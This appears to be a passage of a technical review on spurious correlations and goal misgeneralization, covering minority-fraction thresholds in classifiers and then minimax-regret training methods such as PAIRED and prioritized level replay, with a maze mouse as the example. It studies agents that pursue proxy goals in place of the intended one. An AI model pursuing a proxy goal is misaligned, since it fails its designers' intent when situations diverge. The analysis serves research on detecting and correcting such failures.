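With a learning rate of 0.01, a time of 45 means 4,500 steps. If training always stops at *t* = 10, the critical minority fraction is about 4%. The classifier gets every minority example wrong below that fraction and every one right above it. Training ten times as long, to *t* = 100, lowers the critical fraction to roughly a tenth of that, about 0.47%, and with unlimited training any fraction above zero is enough.

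The switch is sudden only because all minority examples are equally hard. In real data, the core feature is clearer in some examples than in others. The classifier gets the clear ones right first, so accuracy on the minority rises gradually.

After the switch, the influence of the spurious feature fades slowly. At a minority fraction of 1%, *s* equals *c* at *t* = 45, is half of *c* at about 490, and is still a quarter of *c* at about 49,000. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, for a wider class of linear problems, the ratio of *s* to *c* shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

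The threshold also depends on the strength of the spurious feature. If it is *B* times as large as the core feature, then in the first steps *c* grows at a rate of 1 and *s* at a rate of *B*²(1 − 2*m*), so *s* grows faster than *c* only if *B*²(1 − 2*m*) > 1. When the features are equally strong, this never happens, and the classifier classifies the minority correctly from the start. When *B*² is 2, it happens if the minority fraction is below 25%.

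*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for a neural network. The condition gives a precise critical fraction, but that fraction only determines which feature the model learns faster at the start of training. The model may still learn the core feature later.

A minority-fraction threshold is thus a claim about a fixed dataset, loss, target accuracy and learner, including the learner's starting weights and the point at which training stops. This applies to the 1% and 10% thresholds for the mouse.

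### Training length and its limits

LaBonte and Muthukumar obtained a similar dependence on training time for an idealized version of their network with a single neuron. When the core feature starts out weak, it overtakes the spurious one at:

*t* = ln(√*g* / *w*₀) / (2*m*(1 − *m*)*g*), where *g* = ln((1 − *m*)/*m*)

If the core feature's initial strength, *w*₀, is 0.01, the formula gives a time of about 13 at a minority fraction of 10%, 59 at 1% and 404 at 0.1%. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved that a full network behaves this way, but the idealized version again suggests that failure at a small minority fraction may only mean that training stopped too soon.

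Longer training on a finite set of varied examples may not stop a classifier from relying on the spurious feature. If a linear classifier can separate its training examples, long enough training brings it close to the *maximum-margin* solution, which separates them with the smallest possible weights. This solution ignores the spurious feature in the four-point example but often uses it with real images. Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more images takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger set contains more hard cases. Using the spurious feature for the majority and fitting the few minority images individually can therefore take smaller weights than using the core feature for every image.

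They express this with a ratio *r*, which is the weights needed to fit the minority using core features alone divided by the weights needed to fit the whole dataset that way. If the spurious feature has a size of 1, its weight in the final classifier lies between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1. The weight is therefore at least 0.8 when *r* is 0.01 and at most 0.11 when *r* is 0.9. As the minority shrinks, *r* falls towards zero and the classifier relies more on the spurious feature. These bounds also change smoothly, and in this case further training does not remove the problem.

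### Model size and regularization

Large networks can often fit every training example, so they can memorize the minority. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested models of different sizes on 3,000 synthetic examples with a minority fraction of 10%. Each example had 100 noisy core values and 100 much cleaner spurious values. They weighted the groups to count equally in the loss, because models of every size did badly on the worst group under ordinary training.

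The best small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while large models levelled off at about 45%. As the minority fraction shrank, worst-group accuracy fell more for larger models. When the groups were the same size, large models beat all the small ones.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that large models end up with whichever solution requires less memorization. With their settings, a model that uses the spurious values has to memorize the 300 minority examples. A model that uses only the core values would have to memorize about 480, because noise causes even the best possible classifier of this kind to get about 16% of examples wrong. By this count, models would favor the spurious values until the minority fraction reached about 16%, and cleaner core values would lower that threshold. The threshold is only approximate because the count ignores models that mix the two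 kinds of feature.

They also proved a version of this for linear models. If the minority fraction is at most 1 in 2,001, the minority has at least 100 examples, and the spurious feature is clean enough, then a sufficiently large model gets at most a third of the worst group right. These conditions require a dataset of more than 200,000 examples. The theorem does not imply that a higher minority fraction is safe.

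Increasing a model's size can either reduce or increase its reliance on spurious features. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) found that larger models were more robust when task difficulty stayed the same, and that models of a given size relied more on spurious features as the core task became harder. A small network may be unable to learn a complicated core feature. Extra capacity can help a model learn that feature or help it memorize exceptions, and which effect is larger depends on the data and the loss.

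Regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, can also either lower or raise worst-group accuracy. The strong weight penalty that lowered it on Waterbirds was used with ordinary training, where a model that cannot fit everything loses accuracy on the minority because the minority contributes little to the average loss. That reason disappears when the groups count equally, and Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that stronger regularization then improved the worst-group accuracy of large models.

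Choosing the penalty by average performance does not prevent reliance on a spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves that, in linear regression, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases this reliance. A slightly weaker penalty would reduce it but worsen average performance.

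Starting weights also matter. In experiments on composite images, Qiu and colleagues found that networks pretrained on other photographs were much less affected by strong spurious correlations than randomly initialized networks. On Waterbirds, randomly initialized networks fail to learn the core feature at all. A threshold measured on a pretrained network may therefore be far too low for one trained from scratch.

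### Whether the share or the number matters

A 1% minority means 10 examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 10,000 in a dataset of a million. To isolate the effect of the share, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced dataset in which every image appeared once with the spurious feature agreeing with its label and once with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority by ten to one. Networks trained on the result relied more on the spurious feature, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs. The share therefore matters even when the set of distinct examples stays the same.

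Removing majority examples has the opposite effect. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which for Waterbirds leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. They did the same with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognize blond hair and few of the blond people are men. This discarded over 96% of the data. A large model trained on the remaining photographs, with no blond men added, reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. Large models trained on all the photographs with equal group weights scored below 40%, and the best small one scored 74.4%.

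The number of distinct minority examples matters too. When Qiu and colleagues replaced their continuous supply of new examples with a fixed set of 40,000, strong correlations lowered the network's final accuracy. At a minority fraction of 1%, such a set contains about 400 minority examples, and repeated passes add no new ones. A continuous supply at the same fraction keeps adding different minority examples, so the network cannot handle them by memorizing a few hundred exceptions.

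Neither figure predicts accuracy across different datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained standard models on three of them:

| Dataset | Examples in the smallest group | Share of the training set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1.2% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 0.9% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 0.7% | 65.7% |

The task in MultiNLI is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never". CelebA has about 25 times as many examples in its smallest group as Waterbirds but a much lower worst-group accuracy. Of the three datasets, MultiNLI has the smallest share of examples in its smallest group and the highest worst-group accuracy.

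Extra minority examples also need correct labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examined strong models trained on labels from a weaker teacher model. When the teacher had learned from balanced groups, a larger minority fraction in the data it labelled increased the strong model's improvement over the teacher. A teacher that has picked up the spurious correlation tends to mislabel the examples that could correct the strong model, and with such a teacher, moving the data towards equal groups reduced the improvement on all four datasets.

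## Minimax regret and the PAIRED level-building adversary

Domain randomization supplies distinguishing levels at a fixed rate, whatever the agent has learned so far. The alternative is to let an *adversary* choose the levels, using a program that searches for ones in which the current policy does badly. Which levels it finds depends on how it measures poor performance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue for using regret, the policy's shortfall from the best achievable return.

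### Why regret leads to distinguishing levels

Take a mouse that navigates well but always walks to the top-left corner and stays there. In the three example mazes, it does as follows:

| Position of the cheese | Best achievable return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0 |
| On the far side | 0.986 | 0 | 0.986 |
| In a sealed pocket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that maximizes regret picks the far-side maze, the only one of the three levels that distinguishes pursuing the cheese from pursuing the corner. It needs no information about corners to do this. If the mouse had learned to pursue a dish instead, the same adversary would have moved the cheese away from the dish.

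This works for any proxy goal, because pursuing a proxy optimally incurs no regret in a non-distinguishing level but can incur regret greater than *C* in a *C*-distinguishing one. Regret tracks this distinction less closely for real agents, which may make only a short detour to the corner or may still get lost in ordinary mazes.

Regret also ranks the distinguishing levels. If the cheese is *d* steps from the start and off the mouse's route, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.999^(*d* − 1), which is largest when the cheese is one step away. A perfect adversary would therefore start by putting the cheese beside the mouse. Once the mouse had learned to take it, only mazes with more distant cheese would still have high regret. Dennis and colleagues argue more generally that if the reward includes any bonus for speed, maximizing regret favours the easiest levels that the agent still fails.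 The preference is slight in the mouse's mazes because the discount is very mild.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the base share

*Minimax regret* is the aim of making a policy's worst-case regret as small as possible. Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 as a rule for decisions under uncertainty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply it to goal misgeneralization in their Theorem 2:

*If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest that any policy can achieve, then its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible.*

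"Worst-case" here means that an adversary sees the policy and then picks whichever distribution of levels gives the highest average regret. The proof takes four steps:

1. The deployment distribution is one of the distributions that the adversary could pick. The policy's average regret in deployment therefore cannot exceed its worst-case regret.
2. By assumption, the policy's worst-case regret is at most ε above the smallest achievable.
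3. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Since a policy observes the level, a single policy can follow the best behaviour for each level, which leaves the adversary nothing to exploit.
4. The policy's average regret in deployment is therefore at most ε. Average regret equals the shortfall from the best average return, so the shortfall is at most ε as well.

In symbols:

deployment shortfall = deployment regret ≤ worst-case regret ≤ 0 + ε

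This argument doesn't depend on the base share α or the proxy goal, so the guarantee covers every proxy, including those nobody has thought of. In the earlier example for Theorem 1, a corner-seeking mouse counted as nearly optimal in training but fell 0.882 short in deployment. With the same ε of 0.05, minimax regret limits the shortfall to 0.05.

The two theorems use ε for very different tolerances. A policy can be within 0.05 of the best *average* return while failing completely in 5% of mazes. To be within 0.05 of the best *worst-case* regret, it must not fail completely in any solvable maze, because the adversary would pick that maze every time and the regret there would be at least 0.88. Theorem 2's conclusion is strong partly because its premise is demanding. The mice with blind spots that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found would not meet it. The theorem describes the policies that training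 should aim for, but it does not guarantee that a training run will reach one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. Any policy that stays within ε of the best average return under every possible distribution of levels must be within ε of minimax regret. A designer who wants robustness to every shift therefore needs a near-minimax-regret policy, though other training methods might happen to find one.

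### What the guarantee requires

**The deployment levels must lie in the level space.** The first step of the proof fails if deployment includes levels that the adversary could not have chosen. If the simulator can only put cheese in the upper half of the maze, Theorem 2 does not cover mice deployed in mazes with cheese in the lower half. The reward must also be correct throughout the level space, because regret is calculated from it.

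**The policy must be able to observe the level.** Suppose a mouse has to choose between two one-way doors and cannot see which one leads to cheese. Choosing at random minimizes its worst-case regret, which is then about one-half. Training cannot remove this regret, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues call it *irreducible*. It weakens the guarantee for other levels, because a policy can have a regret of one-half in mazes where the cheese is visible and still be minimax optimal. For partly hidden levels, they prove a weaker bound of ε plus the gap between the irreducible regret in the worst case and in deployment. In this example the gap could be one-half, and training can stagnate at that regret.

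**The adversary must be nearly optimal.** If the policy is within ε of the best response to the adversary's levels, and those levels come within δ of the highest regret available, the deployment shortfall is at most ε + δ. This bound grows only linearly with δ, but δ can be large. If the mouse seeks the corner and the adversary never moves the cheese, for example, δ is nearly 1 and the bound rules out almost nothing.

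Even when all these conditions hold, Theorem 2 limits regret but does not guarantee any particular share of distinguishing levels in training. While the mouse is untrained, an adversary could maximize regret using only non-distinguishing levels. Once the mouse has mastered every maze, any mixture of levels is equally good for the adversary, so the share could be 0% or 100%. The share has to rise only between these stages, when the mouse is competent but heads for the wrong place. The theorem therefore cannot replace the 1% and 10% thresholds of domain randomization.

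### Minimizing return instead

A simpler adversary would look for levels where the agent's return is lowest, without calculating the best achievable return. Training against it aims to maximize the agent's worst-case return, a rule known as *maximin*. Dennis and colleagues trace maximin to the statistician Abraham Wald and match domain randomization to Laplace's much older principle of treating all possibilities as equally likely.

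The corner-seeking mouse gets a return of zero in both the far-side maze and the sealed-pocket maze. An adversary that minimizes return therefore scores them equally, although only the far-side maze can teach the mouse anything. Once the mouse learns to find cheese on the far side, the adversary does best by choosing the sealed pocket, where the return is still zero. Every policy gets zero there, so by worst-case return, a mouse that never moves or always goes to the corner is as good as a perfect one.

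Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests. In adversaries that store high-regret levels, they replaced the regret score with the negative of the mouse's latest average return. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of the non-distinguishing mazes as generated. The resulting mice did badly even in ordinary mazes. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the adversaries favoured any level in which the mouse never got a reward, solvable or not, because such levels give the training algorithm nothing to reinforce.

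Two small examples from Dennis and colleagues show how the rules differ. In both, a score of 75 or more counts as success and a score of 0 or less as failure.

- One policy scores 0 in both of two levels. Another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second, where success is impossible. Maximin chooses the policy that never succeeds, because its worst score is higher.
- One policy scores 75 in each of five levels. Five others each score 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one, a different one for each policy. Averaging prefers the policies that fail somewhere, by 80 to 75. Minimax regret prefers the steady policy, whose regret is never more than 25, while each of the others has a regret of 100 in the level it fails.

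Dennis and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of scores among successes and the range among failures. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects such a policy. The mouse's mazes meet the condition on scores because the returns for reaching the cheese differ far less from one another than from zero.

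### How PAIRED builds levels

The remaining difficulty is to compute regret without knowing the best achievable return. A program can calculate it for small mazes, but not for most tasks. Dennis and colleagues proposed to estimate it with a second agent. Their method is called Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED, and it trains three neural networks together:

- The *protagonist* is the agent that the designer wants to train.
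- The *antagonist* is another agent, with the same abilities and the same task.
- The *adversary* builds the levels.

In their maze experiments, the adversary starts with an empty grid that has 169 free cells. It places the agent, then the target, and then up to 50 blocks of wall, one at a time. A random input lets it build different mazes on different occasions. Each round of training then goes as follows:

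1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in it.
3. The program calculates the estimated regret:

estimated regret = antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase the estimated regret, and the protagonist to decrease it.

Neither agent can affect the other's return, so the protagonist can reduce the regret estimate only by doing better itself, and the antagonist can increase it only by doing better. Dennis and colleagues also tried training both agents on the ordinary reward and using regret only for the adversary. This produced more complex behaviour, which they attribute to avoiding the noise that the other agent's varying return adds to the regret.

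The antagonist removes the adversary's incentive to build unsolvable levels. In a maze with a sealed-off target, both agents get zero reward, so the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing. The adversary gains most from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot.

PAIRED's link to minimax regret applies at equilibrium, where no network can do better by changing alone. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy at an equilibrium if the antagonist and the adversary are also making the best joint response to it, meaning that they could not raise the regret even by changing together. The proof treats the pair as a single player, which makes training a two-player zero-sum game. Without the joint condition, they prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

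### The original results and a later correction

Dennis and colleagues tested agents that could see only a small area in front of them, in mazes unlike any the adversary had been told to build. PAIRED protagonists reached the target in 40% of trials in a spiral labyrinth and 18% in a branching maze. Agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary succeeded in 10% and 0% of trials, respectively, and those trained with domain randomization never reached the target in either maze. The shortest path through PAIRED's mazes grew longer during training, which did not happen with the other methods.

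They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop while an adversary pushed on its joints. Once they lifted the limits on the adversary's strength, a return-minimizing adversary made the task impossible and drove the robot's reward to zero, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible.

PAIRED's reported advantage over domain randomization disappeared when both methods had the same block budget. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the original random mazes had a budget of 25 blocks, while the PAIRED adversary could place 50. With 50 blocks for both, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization, because random mazes with that many blocks are complex enough to train a capable agent. With 25 blocks for both, PAIRED averaged 0.2 on their eight test mazes and domain randomization averaged 0.4.

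### When both agents learn the same proxy

These experiments measured how well agents navigate to a target. Dennis and colleagues do not discuss proxy goals. Their formula implies a problem if both agents learn the same proxy goal, though this is an inference rather than an experimental result.

Suppose the protagonist and the antagonist both always walk to the corner and stay there. If the adversary builds the far-side maze, both get a return of zero:

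estimated regret = 0 − 0 = 0, while the true regret is 0.986

The adversary gets zero estimated regret from this maze, just as it does from one with a sealed pocket. If it puts the cheese in the corner, both agents get 0.989 and the estimated regret is still zero. Because the adversary earns the same from every level, it has no incentive to build distinguishing ones.

This situation can be an equilibrium even though the protagonist's worst-case regret is close to 1. Suppose the adversary always puts the cheese in the corner. Neither agent can improve its return, because each already takes the shortest route to the cheese. The adversary cannot raise the estimated regret by moving the cheese, because both agents would then fail.

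The result does not contradict the proof of Dennis and colleagues, which assumes that the adversary and antagonist cannot raise the regret by changing their strategies together. Here they can. If the adversary moved the cheese to the far side and the antagonist learned to fetch it, the estimated regret would rise to 0.986, but neither gains anything by changing alone. Dennis and colleagues' weaker guarantee does hold, since the protagonist does as well as the antagonist in every level, but it does not help when the antagonist also has the wrong goal.

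The antagonist doesn't need to have learned the true goal perfectly to prevent this. If it touched the corner and then went on to the cheese, it would still get about 0.968 in the far-side maze, and the adversary would have a strong incentive to build more mazes like it. The harm occurs when both agents give up the same reward.

Whether the agents learn the same proxy depends on what the adversary builds early in training. An untrained adversary places the target almost at random, so in PAIRED's original mazes the target would land in any given corner only about once in 169 levels, and the agents would have little opportunity to associate that corner with reward. The risk of a shared proxy is greater when a level that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal requires an unusual combination of building choices, or when the adversary has converged on a narrow range of designs.

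### What could break the tie

The protagonist and antagonist start from different random weights, so they could learn different goals by chance. Changing only the random seed changed what some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents preferred. If the antagonist happened to learn the true goal, estimated regret would work as intended. But both agents train on the same levels with the same algorithm, so any bias that makes one proxy easy to learn affects both.

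If only the protagonist learns the true goal, the estimated regret in a distinguishing level becomes negative, which steers the adversary away from such levels. Dennis and colleagues often replaced negative estimates with zero, which would instead make the adversary indifferent to them.

PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's *best* return minus the protagonist's *average* return, so two identical agents can produce a positive estimate if their results vary. Suppose each corner-seeker reaches the cheese by accident in 5% of its episodes in the far-side maze, and the antagonist plays four episodes. The antagonist succeeds at least once about 18.5% of the time, so the estimated regret averages about 0.135. In a corner maze that both agents always solve, the estimate is close to zero. The adversary would then favour the far-side maze, and each accidental success would also reinforce cheese-seeking.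 With a 0.1% chance of success per episode, however, the estimate averages only about 0.003, which noise could easily hide.

There is some evidence that a PAIRED adversary learns badly when its score barely varies between levels. Dennis and colleagues tried a version in which the adversary built mazes by choosing the contents of each grid cell in turn. The longest paths that agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the original design. The researchers suggest that the untrained adversary builds mostly impossible mazes, so both agents fail and regret gives it no signal to learn from. A level that could distinguish between goals would also provide no signal if both agents failed it.

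**More antagonists.** Dennis and colleagues also estimated regret from a population of agents, as the best return minus the average. If one of four agents fetched the far-side cheese and the other three stayed in the corner, the estimated regret would be about 0.74. A larger population makes it more likely that at least one agent has learned the true goal. In the original maze tests, though, the population version did worse than ordinary PAIRED, and so did a version with two agents in which the one doing better served as the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues think this is because the adversary can no longer coordinate with a fixed partner. They did not test whether either variant protects against a shared proxy.

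In the ideal version of PAIRED, the antagonist trains to optimality in each level before the program calculates regret. An antagonist that trained long enough in the far-side maze would find the cheese and keep going back to it. The practical version moves on to new levels long before the antagonist reaches optimality.

A more capable antagonist helps only if it gets more *true* reward in distinguishing levels. If it is only better at reaching the corner, the regret estimate stays at zero. This complicates the hope of Abdel Sadek and colleagues that more capable AI systems will also make more capable adversaries, which would be better at finding rare high-regret situations. Scores computed without an antagonist avoid the shared proxy but have other errors.

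### Failures and repairs in practice

Jiang and colleagues found a different failure in a car-racing game, where the adversary designs a track by choosing up to 12 points for it to curve around. A full lap earns 1,000 points, minus a small penalty for time. The adversary found simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist and kept building them. The protagonist fell so far behind that it could no longer drive the game's original, easier tracks. On 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits, PAIRED protagonists averaged 19 points, compared with 341 for agents trained with domain randomization.

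Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined this failure more closely in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*. After 5 million training steps, the protagonist still could not get around simple circular tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. The estimated regret correctly reflected that the protagonist was failing in levels where success was possible, but the protagonist didn't learn from them. High-regret levels are not enough if the agent almost never stumbles on the behaviour that earns the reward. The same could happen to a corner-seeking mouse, even with an ideal adversary.

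Mediratta and colleagues also found that the adversary tends to settle on a narrow set of designs. It receives its score only after finishing a whole level, which makes it hard to learn which of its many choices mattered, and both agents keep changing in the meantime. In mazes, it placed fewer and fewer blocks as training went on. For goal misgeneralization, this narrowing could slow the search for distinguishing levels and also introduce new proxy goals. For example, an adversary that always put the target in the same area would create a proxy goal that its original level space did not favour.

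Jiang and colleagues combined PAIRED with replay in Replay-Enhanced PAIRED (REPAIRED). Each agent has its own store of high-regret levels. Both agents play each new level the adversary builds, and the results update the adversary and the stores, but the agents train only on levels replayed from their own stores. This lets them return quickly to a useful level that the adversary has stopped building.

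The combined method keeps the minimax regret guarantee at equilibrium, provided that both the adversary and the stores maximize true regret. It raised the average on the 25-block test mazes from 0.2 to 0.4 and the average on the Formula One tracks from 19 to 293, though the Formula One result was still below domain randomization. The adversary still learns from the difference between the two agents, so if both agents pursue the same proxy, it could miss levels that distinguish that proxy from the intended goal.

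**Entropy bonuses and copying.** Mediratta and colleagues tried two main changes. They gave the adversary and both agents an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping choices varied. They also used *behavioural cloning*, which trains one agent to imitate another's choices. In the one-way version, the protagonist copies the antagonist, and in the two-way version, each copies the other.

| Method | Formula One tracks (average points) | Mazes, trained with 25 blocks (solved) | Mazes, trained with 0 to 60 blocks (solved) |
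|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| One-way copying | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| Two-way copying | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| Entropy bonus and one-way copying | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Entropy bonus and two-way copying | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Best comparison method without a learned adversary | 531 | 64% | 61% |

The entropy bonus improved on plain PAIRED in all three settings. Copying was less consistent. Two-way copying gave the best racing result when combined with the bonus, but without the bonus it made agents much worse in mazes. The maze averages come from only five runs per method, so the smaller differences mean little. The figure of 26 for plain PAIRED differs slightly from the 19 that Jiang and colleagues list for the same tracks.

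The two changes probably have opposite effects on a shared proxy, although Mediratta and colleagues did not test this. The entropy bonus should help, because a more varied adversary builds more kinds of level and a more varied antagonist is more likely to find the true reward by chance. Copying makes the agents more alike. It lets the protagonist learn the true goal directly if the antagonist has learned it, but if the antagonist has learned the proxy, copying spreads the proxy and removes the differences that would have revealed it. Two-way copying can also pull an antagonist with the true goal back towards the protagonist's habit.

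Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned adversary with random changes to stored levels, scored by the difference in the two agents' performance. In the mazes with 0 to 60 blocks, agents trained this way solved 50% of the tests, compared with 61% for a similar method whose score needs no second agent. Comparing two agents may therefore be a weak point, but the 50% result varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

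These PAIRED experiments measured whether agents could solve unfamiliar mazes and tracks. None separated a true goal from a proxy, so a better score is little evidence of which goal an agent would pursue if the two called for different actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that making agents more robustly capable without correcting their goals could make outcomes worse. They tested goal misgeneralization with adversaries that replay or edit stored levels, not with PAIRED, and suggested that future work estimate the best achievable return with a separate network, as PAIRED does. Their mazes would suit a direct test of the shared-proxy argument, because a program can calculate the true regret in each maze and compare it with the difference between the two agents' returns.

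## Replaying high-regret levels from a buffer

Instead of building levels, an adversary can draw them at random, as domain randomization does, and keep a buffer of those in which the agent does badly. Under domain randomization alone, a corner-seeking mouse that meets a maze with the cheese on the far side plays it for 128 steps and almost certainly never sees that maze again, whereas the buffer can return the mouse to it hundreds of times, until it has learned to fetch the cheese there.

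### Prioritized level replay

Jiang and colleagues proposed the basic method in *Prioritized Level Replay*, or PLR for short. It requires a simulator that can return to an earlier level, for example by reusing the random seed that generated it, but it needs no control over how the simulator generates levels. Each episode goes as follows:

1. The program decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one.
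2. The agent plays the level and trains on the result.
3. The program gives the level a score for how much the agent could still learn from it.
4. The program ranks all stored levels by score, with rank 1 for the highest, and updates each level's probability of replay.

With a finite set of training levels, the probability of replaying in step 1 equals the fraction of levels already seen, so replay gradually replaces sampling new levels. With an unlimited supply, the designer has to choose the probability. Jiang (2023) tried several values in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* and chose 0.5 for one maze task and 0.95 for another.

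The score is the average size of the errors in the agent's value function, which predicts future reward. Jiang and colleagues reason that these errors are largest at the edge of the agent's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. In a level that is far too hard, the agent learns to expect failure and the errors shrink. This could be a drawback for correcting goals, because a corner-seeking mouse may also learn to expect no reward in a far-side maze.

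The ranks determine one set of probabilities:

P_score(level *i*) = (1/rank of *i*)^(1/β) ÷ the sum of (1/rank)^(1/β) over all stored levels

The *temperature*, β, controls how strongly replay favours the top of the ranking. A lower temperature favours it more.

A score describes how the agent did when it last played the level, and the agent has changed since. PLR therefore calculates another set of probabilities from each level's *staleness*, the number of episodes since the agent last played it:

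P_stale(level *i*) = staleness of *i* ÷ total staleness of all stored levels

The *staleness coefficient*, ρ, sets how the two are mixed:

P_replay = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_stale

Suppose the buffer holds only three mazes, and ρ is 0.1:

| Maze | Rank | Staleness | P_replay when β = 1 | P_replay when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the far side | 1 | 10 | 50.1% | 90.9% |
| Cheese in the corner, mouse sometimes gets lost | 2 | 30 | 27.5% | 3.1% |
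| Cheese in the corner, mouse always succeeds | 3 | 60 | 22.4% | 6.0% |

At the lower temperature, the mouse spends nine-tenths of its replays on the far-side maze. The lowest-ranked maze gets more replays than the middle one because more time has passed since the mouse last played it.

Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, with 200 training levels per game, and got their best results with β and ρ both at 0.1. After adjusting for the games' different scoring scales, agents trained with PLR scored 28% higher on average on new levels than agents trained with uniform sampling. Replay helped only when it took both score and staleness into account. Using raw scores instead of ranks gave similar average returns, but agents did noticeably worse on new levels than on their training levels.

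### Why Robust PLR discards data

PLR trains the agent on both new and replayed levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, by Jiang and colleagues, introduced *Robust PLR*, which updates the policy only on replayed levels. The agent still plays each new level, but only so that the level can be scored. Robust PLR also replaces the value-error score with estimates of regret.

Training on less data seems wasteful, but it strengthens the minimax regret guarantee. Jiang and colleagues model PLR as a game in which two teachers choose the agent's levels. One teacher replays levels with the highest regret, and supplies a fraction *p* of the training levels. The other draws levels at random and supplies the rest. If the game reaches an equilibrium, then:

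worst-case regret ≤ smallest achievable worst-case regret + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − *p*)

Here B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns range from 0 to 1, the last term is 0.1 when *p* is 0.95. When *p* is 0.5 it is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can never exceed 1. If the agent trains only on replays, *p* is 1 and the last term disappears, however much time the agent spends playing new levels to score them. Jiang and colleagues show that for every *p*, some environments come within a constant factor of the bound, so the guarantee really is weaker at lower values of *p*.

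The random levels do harm when no single policy is best in every level, for example because the agent cannot see everything that matters. The agent may then give up performance in the hardest levels to do better in ordinary random ones.

A mouse that sees the whole maze faces no such trade-off, since one policy can be optimal in every maze. If it learned perfectly, it could train on random levels too and lose nothing. Real training stops short of the optimum, however, and a short calculation shows why discarding the random levels still helps. Suppose the mouse ends up within ε of the best average return over all its training levels. Even if the entire shortfall occurs in replayed levels:

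*p* × average regret in replayed levels ≤ ε, so average regret in replayed levels ≤ ε/*p*

If the replay teacher always finds the highest-regret levels, the worst-case regret is also at most ε/*p*. With ε at 0.05, that limit is 0.15 if replays make up a third of training and 0.05 if they make up all of it.

Discarding the random levels also raises the share of training levels that are distinguishing. If 30% of replayed levels are distinguishing, but only a third of training levels are replays, that share is barely above 10%. Without the random levels, it is 30%.

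Robust PLR also worked better in practice. Jiang and colleagues tested it in the car-racing game where PAIRED had failed, and replays made up half of all episodes. On the Formula One tracks, it significantly outperformed ordinary PLR with half as much training data and half as many updates. In mazes, it significantly outperformed both ordinary PLR and domain randomization after the same number of updates. These experiments measured driving and navigation, and did not test whether the agent had learned the true goal or a proxy.

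The guarantee holds only at an equilibrium, and nothing ensures that training will reach one. Jiang and colleagues also stress that replay depends completely on the levels the generator proposes.

### How many distinguishing levels the buffer can collect

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used Robust PLR with a buffer of 4,096 levels. As with domain randomization, each cycle has 256 environments and 32,768 steps, but here the program chooses at random between two kinds of cycle:

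- In a *drawing cycle*, the mouse plays 256 new levels. The program estimates its regret in each of them, and the buffer keeps the levels with the highest estimates. The policy does not change.
- In a *replay cycle*, the mouse plays 256 levels from the buffer. The program updates the policy and the regret estimates.

There are two drawing cycles for every replay cycle on average. Only replay cycles count towards the 200 million training steps. Assuming that each environment keeps the same level for a whole cycle, a run in either of the cheese environments has:

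- 200,000,000 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 6,100 replay cycles
- 2 × 6,100 ≈ 12,200 drawing cycles
- 12,200 × 256 ≈ 3.1 million newly drawn levels
- 6,100 × 256 ≈ 1.6 million training places, each of which one replayed level fills for one cycle

The next table shows how many of the newly drawn levels are distinguishing, along with the number under domain randomization, which trains on each level once. The last column shows how often the mouse would replay each distinguishing level if these levels filled 10% of the training places, roughly the share that domain randomization needs in Cheese in the Corner.

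| Base share (α) | Distinguishing levels under domain randomization | Distinguishing levels drawn by Robust PLR | Replays of each, at a training share of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,600 | 31,000 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1,600 | 3,100 | 50 |
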